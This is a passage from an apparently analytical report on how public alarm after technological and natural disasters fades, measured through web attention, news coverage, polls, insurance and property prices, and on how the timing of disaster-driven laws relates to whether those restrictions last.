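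The slow group follows a power law, which has no fixed half-life. With the typical exponent for air accidents, 0.31, the time since the peak has to grow about ninefold for the remaining interest to halve. Interest would fall to half its day-10 level around day 94.

Part of this uniformity comes from how the researchers chose their events. They dropped any page that peaked below 1,000 views or five or more days after the event, so a scandal that built up slowly would not have qualified. These rules removed 64 of the 107 air accidents.

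Igarashi and colleagues compared their model with an earlier two-part curve by Candia and colleagues, who split attention into communicative memory, which people sustain by talking, and cultural memory, which survives in records. Talk drains away at the rate p + r, where r is the part that turns into records, and the records fade at a slower rate, q. If attention starts with N units of talk and no records, then at time t it is

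S(t) = N × [(p − q) × exp(−(p + r)t) + r × exp(−qt)] ÷ (p + r − q)

The first term soon shrinks to almost nothing, leaving only the second. Candia and colleagues fitted the curve to citations of scientific papers and patents, and to online interest in songs, films and athletes. The talking phase lasts for years in those fields, so for disasters the shape of the curve is more useful than its numbers.

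Researchers have not settled the mathematical form of the slow part of the decline. For air accidents, the two models fit almost equally well, typically explaining 85 and 82 per cent of the variation. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) uses a third form, a declining power law plus a constant. When a public figure dies, the power-law part drops below the constant after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

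Japanese searches about nuclear power plants fell quickly after Fukushima and then more slowly, a pattern that a single exponential does not fit. Sun, Kurosaki and McLellan (2026), in *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan*, analysed twenty years of Google Trends data for the country's 47 prefectures. Searches fell to roughly half their peak in about a week. After five weeks they were still at around 20 per cent of the peak, whereas a constant half-life of one week would have left only 3 per cent. A sum of two exponentials can reproduce both figures. For example, 65 per cent of the peak could fade with a half-life of four days and 35 per cent with a half-life of six weeks, although many other combinations would fit two data points. Within a year, searches were close to their level before the accident.

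Searches measure curiosity and practical need as well as fear. In March 2011 Japanese people were looking up what a sievert is, where to find petrol and when the next planned blackout would come, and the earthquake prompted many of those searches. Searches also don't measure what people conclude. Polls put clear opposition to nuclear power at 20 to 30 per cent before the Fukushima accident and at 70 per cent some months later, when searches had already fallen sharply.

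Google Trends also gives only an index relative to the highest point, not the number of searches, and *Public interest trends for COVID-19 and pandemic trajectory* warns that providers may change their methods without publishing the changes. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of language models that needed a measure of attention to events, preferred Wikipedia views because they are absolute and archived. It notes, however, that an event can be enormous in one country and barely visible in English. According to *Analyzing and modeling public interest in fishery resources*, Google Trends excludes queries that Google's own AI search features generate. People who ask a chatbot instead of searching aren't counted either, so a search peak in 2026 is hard to compare with one in 2011.

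### News coverage

Newspapers cover a disaster for much longer than web users stay interested in it. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, the economist Matthew Kahn (2007) studied Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* and two chemical disasters (the toxic dump at Love Canal in New York State and the gas leak at Bhopal in India). He counted the *New York Times* articles about each disaster every month for three years, by which time the count had fallen to zero. Coverage of the broader subject, such as oil spills in general, returned to normal after a couple of years.

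The *Times* seems a fair guide to American news in that period, since Kahn found a correlation above 0.7 between its monthly coverage and mentions on the evening television news. He also estimated that from 1989 to 1991 the paper ran 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than expected from the long-term trend and the amount of oil spilled.

Congressional interest lasted longer still. Kahn counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in hearings during the 1979–80 Congress and three during the 1987–88 Congress, which gives a half-life of about two years.

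Recent online news coverage seems to rise and fall much faster. For *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, Lugos and Gruppi (2026) collected 126,602 articles published around the time of twelve American events between 2019 and 2025. Six were disasters, including the Maui wildfires, and six were attacks, including the Uvalde school shooting. On average, the number of articles peaked on day five at roughly three times its baseline and returned to baseline after about ten days.

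None of the twelve events was a technology accident, and measurement stopped after 30 days, too early to detect a revival in the third month. The two studies also measure different things. A keyword search of the *Times* would count a passing reference to Three Mile Island in an article about electricity bills, whereas Lugos and Gruppi measured how intense the coverage was from day to day. But coverage probably also fades faster now. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023) cites research showing that printed coverage has faded more quickly since social media arrived.

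That paper defines the half-life of a news story as the time until half of the articles about it have appeared. If coverage decays as a single exponential, this equals the ordinary half-life. A long trickle of follow-up stories makes it longer, so published half-lives are not always comparable.

Counts of news articles measure what editors choose to print, which depends partly on how far away the event is. *The Newsworthiness of Brazilian Distress* (2026) found that German coverage of landslides and wildfires in Brazil mostly spiked for one or two days. Counts also miss changes in what the articles are about. In the articles on attacks that Lugos and Gruppi studied, "legislation" became a prominent term around day 30, long after the number of articles had returned to normal.

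### Polls

When polls ask people to name the country's most important problem, nuclear safety can fall down the list because petrol has become expensive, even if nobody feels safer. Pollsters also ask the question too rarely to show how long a short alarm lasts. The 79 Gallup polls that Peters and Hogwood used were spread over 46 years, fewer than two a year. Search data may help fill the gaps. Mellon, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that carefully chosen search terms can track the polled importance of issues in the United States, Britain and Spain.

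Attitude polls can detect a lasting change that search data miss, but pollsters tend to ask about fear only while it is news. Shortly after Three Mile Island, 41 per cent of Americans told one poll they were "deeply disturbed" by the accident. According to *Resources*, none of the later polls asked again how serious people thought the accident was, so nobody can trace how the fear changed over time.

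### A worked example from Three Mile Island

Harris's question about building more nuclear plants is the nearest substitute. After the accident, supporters' lead over opponents fell by 25 points. In August, about four months later, 7 of those points were still missing. For an exponential curve, the half-life is the time elapsed, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the logarithm of the first loss over the remaining loss:

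4 × ln 2 ÷ ln(25 ÷ 7) ≈ 2.2 months

The following January, about nine months after the low point, 14 points were missing:

9 × ln 2 ÷ ln(25 ÷ 14) ≈ 10.8 months

Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they use a curve that doesn't fit the data. With a half-life of 2.2 months, only about 1.4 points should still have been missing by January, a tenth of the actual shortfall.

The Kemeny Commission's report revived concern at the end of October. Opponents led in two polls that autumn, so the missing lead was more than 26 points, larger than just after the accident. A curve that only falls can't fit that increase, so it makes more sense to treat the report as a second shock and measure the fading again from there. If the new low came in mid-November, the missing lead fell from at least 26 points to 14 in two months, a half-life of 2.2 months or a little less. Concern apparently faded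 at about the same speed both times. The eleven-month figure comes from fitting a single curve to both periods.

These figures are rough. A poll of 1,200 people measures a lead only to within five or six points. If the lead in August was really 12 points below its level before the accident, the first half-life would be nearly four months. Support for nuclear power was also slipping before the accident, so some of the drop that remained in January might have happened anyway.

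Opinion after *Deepwater Horizon* followed a single exponential more closely, at least for the first nine months. In Pew's polls, support for offshore drilling fell by 19 points. It was still 12 points below its starting level after four months and 6 points below after nine, which gives half-lives of 6.0 and 5.4 months. But petrol prices were rising, so the half-lives reflect higher prices as well as fading alarm.

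### Insurance and house prices

Behaviour is harder to fake than a poll answer, so Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used flood insurance sales to study how Americans respond to floods. Nearly every US flood policy comes from a federal programme that sets prices nationally, and a flood does not raise a homeowner's premium. A jump in sales after a flood therefore suggests that people have become more worried, or at least more aware of the risk.

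Gallagher followed US communities from 1990 to 2007, a period with 643 floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. He compared the number of flood insurance policies per person in each flooded community with the number in the year before its flood, adjusting for state trends. The number was 8 per cent higher in the year of the flood and 9 per cent higher the year after. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In estimates from hurricanes and from other flood data, the increase disappears sooner, after three to five years.

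The fear itself probably lasted less than nine years. Some people keep their flood insurance out of habit, paying when the insurer sends a renewal notice, and the government requires some recipients of disaster aid to keep theirs. Because the data are annual, they could not show a fear that lasted only a month.

Alarm can also fade because the population changes. The extra insurance disappeared quickly in growing communities but stayed near its higher level in shrinking ones. Newcomers who never saw the flood would explain this, but counties where more people moved in did not differ significantly from the rest, so Gallagher could not separate forgetting from migration.

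Television spread the effect to communities that had not flooded. In those that shared a television market with a flooded community, insurance purchases rose about a third as much as in the flooded one, and the increase lasted six years. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference.

House prices near reactors give less consistent results. Tanaka and Zabel (2018), in *Valuing nuclear energy risk*, found that Fukushima affected prices near American plants, mainly within about four kilometres. *U.S. housing prices and the Fukushima nuclear accident* reports no relative fall near American reactors. They could both be right if the effect is so local that it averages out in a wider comparison. Ando, Dahlberg and Engström (2017), in *The risks of nuclear disaster and its impact on housing prices*, found no effect near Swedish plants. In Germany, asking prices near plants that had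 been running fell by almost 5 per cent, but the government was closing those plants, so buyers may have been worried about jobs as much as radiation.

Prices of land contaminated by the Fukushima accident are a stronger test of how fast alarm fades. *Measuring Long-term Effects of the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant Accident* (Yukutake and Sugawara, 2017) found that radioactive caesium in the soil lowered land prices, but the effect disappeared after one year. Caesium-134 takes two years to lose half its radioactivity and caesium-137 takes thirty, so prices recovered well before the contamination could have decayed. Clean-up work and compensation may account for some of the recovery.

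House prices reflect only the people who buy and sell, and people terrified of reactors probably would not have bought a house beside one even before an accident. Martin Heintzelman, who studied property values after oil-train accidents, told the University of Delaware that only people "directly affected and very near an accident" seem to respond.

### What keeps alarm going

Another disaster of the same kind is the most obvious cause of renewed alarm. When a second flood hit the same community, Gallagher found the same jump in insurance and the same slow decline as after the first. A new event can also renew attention to earlier ones. *Memory Remains* (2016) traces how readers move from Wikipedia articles about a new air crash to articles about previous crashes.

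Repetition can dull attention too. *Public Information Demand During the 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* compares Google searches across six Ebola outbreaks. On a scale where the 2014 epidemic in West Africa peaked at 100, the Congolese outbreak of 2018 to 2020 reached only 5, although it killed 2,299 people, and the 2026 outbreak reached 6. The 2014 epidemic was by far the largest, so novelty is only part of the explanation. Also, unlike people whose homes flood a second time, most people searching for Ebola were never near it.

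Investigations and trials produce news that can interrupt the fading of attention. García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that their curves fitted badly when news such as the recovery of the black box followed soon after a crash. The Kemeny report disrupted the Harris series in the same way, on a larger scale. The 2019 collapse of a mining dam at Brumadinho was one of the few Brazilian disasters that kept returning to the news in Germany. Pending decisions have a similar effect. From 2012 onwards, people in Japanese prefectures with reactors again searched for nuclear power more than people in other prefectures did, and the gap widened as reactors began to restart.

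Anniversaries have a smaller effect. Igarashi and colleagues noticed that page views rose again around day 365, so they used only the first 300 days of data. A memorial can remind people of an accident every year, but they seldom learn anything new from it, as they can from an inquiry.

The evidence on whether victims make alarm last longer is mixed. Alarm peaks higher after accidents with more deaths, but it does not fade more slowly. In the same way, searches in Japan were most intense near Fukushima but faded at a similar rate in prefectures less than 250 kilometres away and in those more than 750 kilometres away. People in Fukushima Prefecture were still searching more than those in any other prefecture in 2024. A small group may stay concerned for years after the average has returned to normal, as did the relatives who lobbied Congress over the 737 MAX.

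Competing news presumably shortens alarm, as Downs thought, but its effect is difficult to isolate. The pandemic displaced the Boeing 737 MAX from the news in 2020, and nobody can say how long people would otherwise have remembered it. Sometimes everyday interests also draw attention away. By late March 2011, while the Fukushima reactors were still out of control, questions such as "what is a smartphone" were taking a growing share of Japanese searches.

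### Typical speeds

Web searches about Fukushima fell most of the way back to normal within five weeks. By that measure, nearly every law in the cases so far passed after attention had faded. Kahn's newspaper counts took two to three years to return to normal. The American laws of 1980, 1990 and 2020 each passed within two years of the latest accident, before coverage would have faded by that measure. Newspaper coverage is probably the better measure for legislation, because politicians respond more to the news than to what people look up. The rows on opinion and behaviour show how long the effects of attention can last, but they cannot show when attention ended.

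| Measure | Time to fall by half | Time to return close to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views after air accidents (Igarashi and colleagues) | 1.5 days at first, far slower after day 10 | No fixed time |
| Online news after American disasters and attacks (Lugos and Gruppi) | Days | About 10 days |
| Japanese searches after Fukushima (Sun and colleagues) | About a week | Within a year |
| Avoidance of the DC-10 after the 1989 crash | About a month | About two months |
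| Lost support for new reactors after Three Mile Island | About two months after each shock | Not reached by January 1980 |
| Lost support for drilling after *Deepwater Horizon* | Five to six months | 21 months |
| Price discount on contaminated Japanese land (Yukutake and Sugawara) | Less than a year | About a year |
| *New York Times* coverage of disasters (Kahn) | Probably months | Two to three years |
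| Extra flood insurance (Gallagher) | Several years | About nine years |

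## When laws pass after a disaster, and what happens to late bills

If legislators respond to newspaper coverage, they have two or three years to act after a disaster before attention fades. But Kahn's study of the US House of Representatives suggests that attention often doesn't change how they vote.

### Do disasters change votes?

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Kahn counted newspaper articles and also analysed 380 House votes on environmental questions between 1973 and 2002. The League of Conservation Voters had marked each vote as important and identified the pro-environment side. Kahn picked out 15 votes that followed Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the *Exxon Valdez*, and compared each member's record on them with their record on other environmental votes in the same year.

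On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the disaster votes. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss those votes, up from a usual absence rate of 9.8 per cent.

Kahn attributes this to overreach by environmentalists. Sponsors of the disaster measures took the pro-environment side in 73 per cent of their own votes, against 57 per cent for other sponsors. Once he accounted for the sponsor's record, the difference in voting almost disappeared. In a UCLA press release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, he said the resulting legislation often "goes too far" and loses the votes of members who had supported other environmental measures that year. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because he measured how green the sponsors were, not how strict their proposals were.

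The study is weaker evidence on whether disasters produce laws than its headline result suggests. Fourteen of the 15 votes were on amendments, and the League mostly scores votes that divide the House. It left out the 375–5 vote that passed the House's oil-spill bill in 1989, and a 350–10 vote after Three Mile Island for more money to train nuclear inspectors. The pro-environment side also won eight of the 15 votes. Four of those wins defeated amendments that would have weakened a bill, and environmental overreach cannot explain those four votes. Kahn himself stressed that the disasters had not reduced regulation.

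The average also combines very different responses to individual disasters. Members were 15 points more likely to vote pro-environment after Love Canal and 27 points less likely after Chernobyl. But the Chernobyl figure comes from only three votes in the summer of 1987. Two were held because the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, was about to expire. Congress would have had to deal with it even without Chernobyl.

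The liability votes allow a comparison over time because the House had voted on a similar proposal in 1975, before either reactor accident. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting higher liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. The two proposals were not identical, and much else changed in the twelve years between them, but the votes show no sign that the accidents frightened members into being stricter.

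Disasters may have a different effect when they hit a member's own voters. Members of Congress become more likely to support environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane strikes their district. But *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* found that right after a natural disaster, television news covers politics less and members vote more often with their special-interest donors. An industry that has just caused a disaster probably wouldn't escape attention this way, though other industries might.

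### The evidence across countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested whether natural hazards were linked to policy change in 85 countries. Under a United Nations plan, governments had graded their own progress on 22 disaster-preparedness activities from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the average grades for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015 to see whether countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards in the first period improved more in the second.

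Countries hit harder by disasters did not improve their grades more. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan, for example, both had losses far above their long-term averages, but Chile's grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the study, while Japan's did not change.

Japan's result shows why the finding applies only loosely to technology. During those years Japan replaced its nuclear regulator and rewrote its reactor safety standards, but the questionnaire covered general disaster preparedness and was not designed to record either change. Governments also graded themselves. More importantly, after a technology accident, unlike a flood, there is usually a company to regulate or a licence to suspend, and inspectors can often say which rule was missing.

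The finding that severity does not predict reform probably does carry over, as the two oil spills suggest. Galanis (2026) makes the related argument that climate disasters can strengthen people's beliefs about the problem while reducing the policy that follows.

### How long the laws took

The table gives the time from the disaster to the law, or to the latest known outcome where no law has passed.

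| Disaster | Measure | Time or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Love Canal, 1978 | Superfund act on toxic waste | 28 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Nuclear regulator's authorisation act | 15 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Six-month moratorium on new permits | Rejected after 8 months |
| Bhopal, 1984 | US act on reporting toxic emissions | 22 months |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
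| Sago mine explosion, 2006 | US mine safety act | 5 months |
| Chatsworth train collision, 2008 | US rail safety act | 5 weeks |
| Upper Big Branch mine explosion, 2010 | US mine safety bill | Rejected after 8 months |
| *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010 | Offshore safety and liability bill | Never passed the Senate |
| Fukushima, 2011 | German closing dates for reactors | About 4 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Japanese act creating a new regulator | 15 months |
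| Grenfell Tower fire, 2017 | Building Safety Act | 58 months |
| Second 737 MAX crash, 2019 | Aircraft certification act | 21 months |
| East Palestine derailment, 2023 | Railway Safety Act | Not passed by October 2026 |
| Washington midair collision, 2025 | ROTOR Act | Agreed but not passed after 22 months |

Of the ten measures that became law, five took between 15 and 22 months. Only three took less than a year, and in each case legislators could build on earlier work or were under pressure from further accidents. Both houses of Congress had already passed versions of the rail safety bill when two trains collided at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Germany was largely returning to a nuclear phase-out it had legislated in 2002. After the Sago explosion killed 12 miners in West Virginia, more miners died in other accidents that spring.

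This list covers well-known disasters, and a law helps keep a disaster well known. It therefore gives a fair idea of how long successful bills take, but not of how often bills succeed.

### Rail safety after East Palestine

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* reports that 38 cars left the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Days later, emergency crews released and burned the chemicals in five tank cars. A black cloud spread over the town, but nobody died.

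Ohio's two senators, Democrat Sherrod Brown and Republican JD Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act within four weeks of the February 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. The bill would have raised the maximum fines and required more trackside detectors for hot bearings and at least two crew members on most freight trains. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in May 2023 by 16 votes to 11, with most of the committee's Republicans opposed. The full Senate never voted on it, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

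The bill did not become law, even though it had sponsors from both parties and Donald Trump's support. Congress also had almost two years to act, because the train derailed in the second month of its term. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground at about the same point in an earlier Congress.

One difference is that in 1989 most of the shipping and oil industry wanted some kind of federal law, whereas the railways could accept the existing one. The railways also promised to install about 1,000 more detectors, and in 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required two-person crews on most trains by regulation. Each step dealt with part of the problem and probably made a law seem less urgent. The final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, came out in the summer of 2024 but did not revive the bill.

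Supporters' next opportunity was the law that funds roads and public transport, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In July, Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for highways, said she was leaning against adding the rail measure to any extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). Free-market groups were also campaigning against the bill (Progressive Railroading, *Free market coalition authors letter against Railway Safety Act*). In October, an editorial in Capito's home state of West Virginia complained that politicians had "sat on their hands" since the derailment (News and Sentinel, 2026, *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored*).

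### Aviation safety after the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Aircraft near busy airports must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but not ADS-B In, which shows pilots nearby aircraft. The military could switch off ADS-B Out for sensitive missions, and it was off in the helicopter during a training flight.

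The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport within days and made the main restrictions permanent in March 2025. Congress took much longer. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act that December. It would have required aircraft to carry ADS-B In by the end of 2031 and limited the military's exemption.

In February 2026 the House considered the bill under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The day before the vote, the Pentagon withdrew its support, citing costs and security risks, according to Rose's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026). The vote was 264 to 133. Reuters' *US House fails to pass aviation safety bill after Pentagon drops support* (2026) reports that the bill fell one vote short.

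Two House committee chairmen who opposed the ROTOR Act had their own bill, the ALERT Act. The House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026) described the bill as a response to all 50 recommendations in the NTSB's final report, which was published a week before the failed vote. The NTSB did not endorse the first version. It backed a revised one in March, but most of the victims' families still wanted tougher requirements, according to Funk's *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill* (2026). The House passed the bill on 14 April by 396 votes to 10, CBS News reported in *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

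By then both houses had voted overwhelmingly for reform, but in different bills. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, reports that the NTSB was still urging them to reconcile the two in July. Negotiators settled the civilian provisions in November and the military ones on 7 December. The Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that committee leaders expected to put the text into a large year-end package, most likely a government funding bill, with a vote that week.

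The agreed text requires ADS-B In for civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace, with an exception for special high-security missions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that routine and training flights will no longer be exempt from broadcasting, and that the FAA will have a year to change its rules. The Pentagon's objection delayed the bill by most of a year but, judging by these summaries, did not save the exemption the Army had been using.

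### The Building Safety Act after Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The refurbished tower had cladding panels with a flammable plastic core. A fire at Lakanal House in south London had killed six people in 2009, and in 2013 the coroner had urged the government to clarify its guidance on fire safety in buildings. The government had still not finished revising the guidance when Grenfell burned.

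In July 2017, the month after the fire, ministers asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former head of the Health and Safety Executive, to review the building regulations. Her final report, in May 2018, recommended a new regulator for tall residential buildings and clear responsibility for safety at each stage of a building's life. It did not recommend the ban on combustible cladding that survivors and bereaved families had demanded, but the government said the same day that it would consult on one. The ban took effect in December 2018, eighteen months after the fire, and covered the outside walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres high. Ministers could impose it through regulations, without a new act.

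The new regulator did need an act. The government published a draft bill in July 2020 and introduced the full bill a year later. In between, Parliament passed the shorter Fire Safety Act, which made clear that owners' fire-safety duties covered outside walls. The Building Safety Act became law on 28 April 2022 and created the regulator that Hackitt had proposed. Builders of tall blocks now need the regulator's approval before construction starts and again before anyone moves in.

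Brexit, an election and the pandemic all took up parliamentary time. But a British government with a majority can generally pass a bill whenever it makes the bill a priority, so a late bill is less likely to fail in Parliament than in Congress. Ministers had also accepted Hackitt's main recommendations in 2018, and dropping them would have meant publicly breaking a promise to the families.

Public attention also lasted because the harm continued. Surveyors found dangerous cladding on hundreds of other buildings, and people who had bought flats in them could not afford the repairs or sell their homes. In February 2022, after a long campaign by these leaseholders, the government added protections against many of those costs to the bill. An act passed in 2019 would probably have been weaker, without these protections, because few people then understood how much the repairs would cost.

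### How late bills get through

**Must-pass bills.** The aircraft certification act of 2020 became law as part of a spending package, and the ROTOR Act's supporters hope to use the same route. Congress also attached the Post-Katrina Reform Act to a homeland security spending bill in October 2006, thirteen months after the hurricane. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill helps more by finding time for it in a crowded calendar than by winning votes. Each of the two aviation safety bills had already passed its own chamber almost unopposed, while Capito resisted adding the more contentious rail measure. Congress can also use must-pass bills to loosen rules, as it did when it removed the cockpit-alerting deadline for the 737 MAX.

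Inquiry reports give legislators a text that neither side wrote. Their influence is clearest in the content of laws, as in the Building Safety Act, which follows the structure Hackitt proposed. They do less to win majorities. The NTSB's findings on East Palestine changed nothing in Congress, and the nuclear moratorium failed in 1979 despite the Kemeny report.

A late bill may pass soon after a second accident. The Senate passed its mine safety bill on 24 May 2006, almost five months after the Sago explosion but four days after another explosion killed five miners in Kentucky. Lawmakers can also use proposals left over from earlier disasters. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) describes Birkland's finding that the loss of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and TWA flight 800 in 1996 had already put many aviation security ideas "on the shelf".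 Congress used them within ten weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

A second disaster can also lead lawmakers to correct a law passed in haste. After the September 11 attacks, Congress moved the federal emergency agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security and took away its preparedness work. Birkland argued in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks had revealed little wrong with emergency management. Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA in an act passed after Hurricane Katrina. Birkland also judged that the opportunity for major change had passed by a little over three years after the hurricane, when the economy and two wars dominated politics.

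Relatives of the dead organised to lobby for the certification act, the aviation safety bills and the Building Safety Act. Politicians thank them, but this is weak evidence of influence because politicians may also thank families who made little difference. The British cladding ban is better evidence, since the families wanted it and the official reviewer had not recommended it. After the Washington collision, relatives kept returning to the Capitol, and in November 2026 they stood around 67 empty chairs on its west front. East Palestine had angry residents but no bereaved families, which may partly explain why its bill lost momentum. But relatives of the 29 men killed at Upper Big Branch also lobbied, and the mine safety bill still failed.

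When a law is about to expire, Congress has to return to the subject whether or not the public is interested. The taxes that paid for Superfund ran out in September 1985, nine months after the Bhopal gas leak. While renewing the programme that December, the House voted 212 to 211 to make polluters report their toxic emissions publicly, and the requirement became law the following October. The deadline was not the only pressure, since a leak from another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had sent more than a hundred people to hospital in August 1985. Congress also strengthened the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, when renewing it, though this took longer. In 1987 the House refused to make reactor owners compensate victims in full, but the renewal passed in 1988 raised the industry's maximum liability about tenfold, to roughly $7 billion.

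### How many late bills fail

Nobody appears to have counted what share of disaster bills fail if they have not passed within a year or two of the disaster. The passage rate for all bills introduced in Congress, only a few per cent, is a poor comparison because most of those bills never had serious support. Seven of the ten laws in the table passed more than a year after the disaster, so late passage is common among laws, but most late bills may still fail.

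A proper count would require tracking every bill that cited a particular disaster, including those that never left committee, through later Congresses. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as the same bill. The ROTOR Act, for example, failed in the House in February 2026, but most of its main provisions were in the text that negotiators agreed on in December.

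## Which restrictions outlast the alarm

A restriction can be repealed, weakened or left unenforced after it is adopted. The table covers 21 restrictions from the nuclear, aviation and oil cases. It counts months to adoption from the accident (from the second crash, for the 737 MAX) and years of survival from adoption. "Yes" means the main requirement still applied, even if its details had been amended. "Not due" means the restriction is still in force but too young to judge.

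| Restriction | Instrument | Months after the accident | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in US reactor licensing | Agency pause | Within 8 | No | No | No |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 kept shut | Agency order | Within 6 | Yes | No | No |
| INPO's inspections of US reactors | Industry body | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency plans for US reactors | Agency rule | 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
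| Sweden's 2010 deadline for closing reactors | Parliamentary decision after a referendum | About 14 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeal of Italy's siting powers and payments | Referendum | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bar on ENEL's foreign nuclear ventures | Referendum | 18 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Closure of Caorso and Trino | Government decision | 51 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Double hulls for tankers in US waters | Statute | 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
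| Germany's closing dates for reactors | Statute | 4 | Yes | Yes | Not due |
| Shutdown of Hamaoka | Informal request | 2 | Yes | Yes | Not due |
| Japan's new nuclear regulator | Statute | 15 | Yes | Yes | Not due |
| Japan's forty-year limit on reactors | Statute | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan's goal of ending nuclear power | Ministers' policy | 18 | No | No | No |
| Swiss ban on new reactors | Statute approved by referendum | 74 | Yes | Not due | Not due |
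| US deep-water drilling moratorium | Departmental order | 1 | No | No | No |
| Split of the US offshore regulator | Departmental order | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| US well-control rule | Agency rule | 72 | Weakened | Weakened | Not due |
| FAA control of MAX airworthiness certificates | Agency decision | 8 | Yes | No | No |
| US aircraft certification act | Statute | 21 | Yes | Not due | Not due |
| The act's cockpit-alerting deadline for the MAX | Statute | 21 | No | No | No |

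Of the seventeen restrictions that are at least ten years old, twelve were still intact after ten years, and of the nine that are at least twenty years old, five were still intact after twenty. Downs's view that what governments create at the peak of alarm almost always persists looks roughly right for the first decade but too strong for the second. The sample probably overstates how long restrictions last, because accidents that led to lasting rules are easier to remember.

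In Kahn's study, newspaper coverage took two to three years to return to normal. Eighteen of the restrictions came within that period and three after it. All three late restrictions lasted at least five years, although BSEE had loosened the well-control rule by then, and the Italian closures have lasted 36 years. The strict claim that a restriction lasts only if it is institutionalised before attention fades is therefore wrong.

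However, the table leaves out proposals that were never adopted, such as the offshore safety bill of 2010. Delay may do most of its harm before adoption, when a bill can still stall, and survival rates cannot measure that harm.

### The rows that do not fit

Five restrictions became official in time but later lost their force: Sweden's deadline, the bar on ENEL's foreign ventures, Japan's forty-year limit, the split of the offshore regulator and the cockpit-alerting deadline. These cases are consistent with the "only if" claim, but they show that becoming official early gives a restriction little protection when a company or a government wants to change it and can do so easily. Sweden's reactors were still running, for example, and the American interior secretary needed only to sign an order to undo the split of the offshore regulator.

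An informal restriction can evidently last when it gives an official a power worth keeping. By Japanese custom, a governor must consent before a reactor restarts, and this helped to keep Kashiwazaki-Kariwa shut for years after the regulator had approved the plant. Hamaoka is a weaker example of a halt that lasted without any law, because new safety standards kept it shut from 2013. INPO is also a weaker example because, although no statute backs it, it is a standing organisation and so counts as institutionalised.

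The three late restrictions all began with government decisions made during the alarm, so they fit the looser claim that a restriction only has to be started in that period. That claim is hard to refute, because some official has nearly always started something after a large accident. Belgium's phase-out law is a better test. Parliament passed it in 2003, almost seventeen years after Chernobyl, and it remained in force for 22 years, although parliament let five of the seven reactors run longer in that time. Germany's similar law of 2002 lasted only eight years before a new government weakened it. Green parties were in government in both countries when the laws passed, so an organised party can sometimes bring about restrictions, as public alarm does.

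### Early adoption or stronger alarm?

A badly frightened public might push a law through quickly and also defend it for years. Laws passed soon after a disaster would then last longer even if their timing made no difference.

Measures that came out of the same alarm at about the same time help to separate the two explanations. Italians voted on the siting powers and ENEL's foreign ventures on the same ballot, but only the result on siting powers lasted twenty years. Japan's parliament created the regulator three months before ministers adopted the goal of ending nuclear power, and the regulator outlasted the goal. Congress passed the cockpit-alerting deadline together with the rest of the certification act. Alarm and timing were nearly identical within each pair, so they don't explain the different outcomes. The measure that failed either had no legal force or blocked something a company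 badly wanted.

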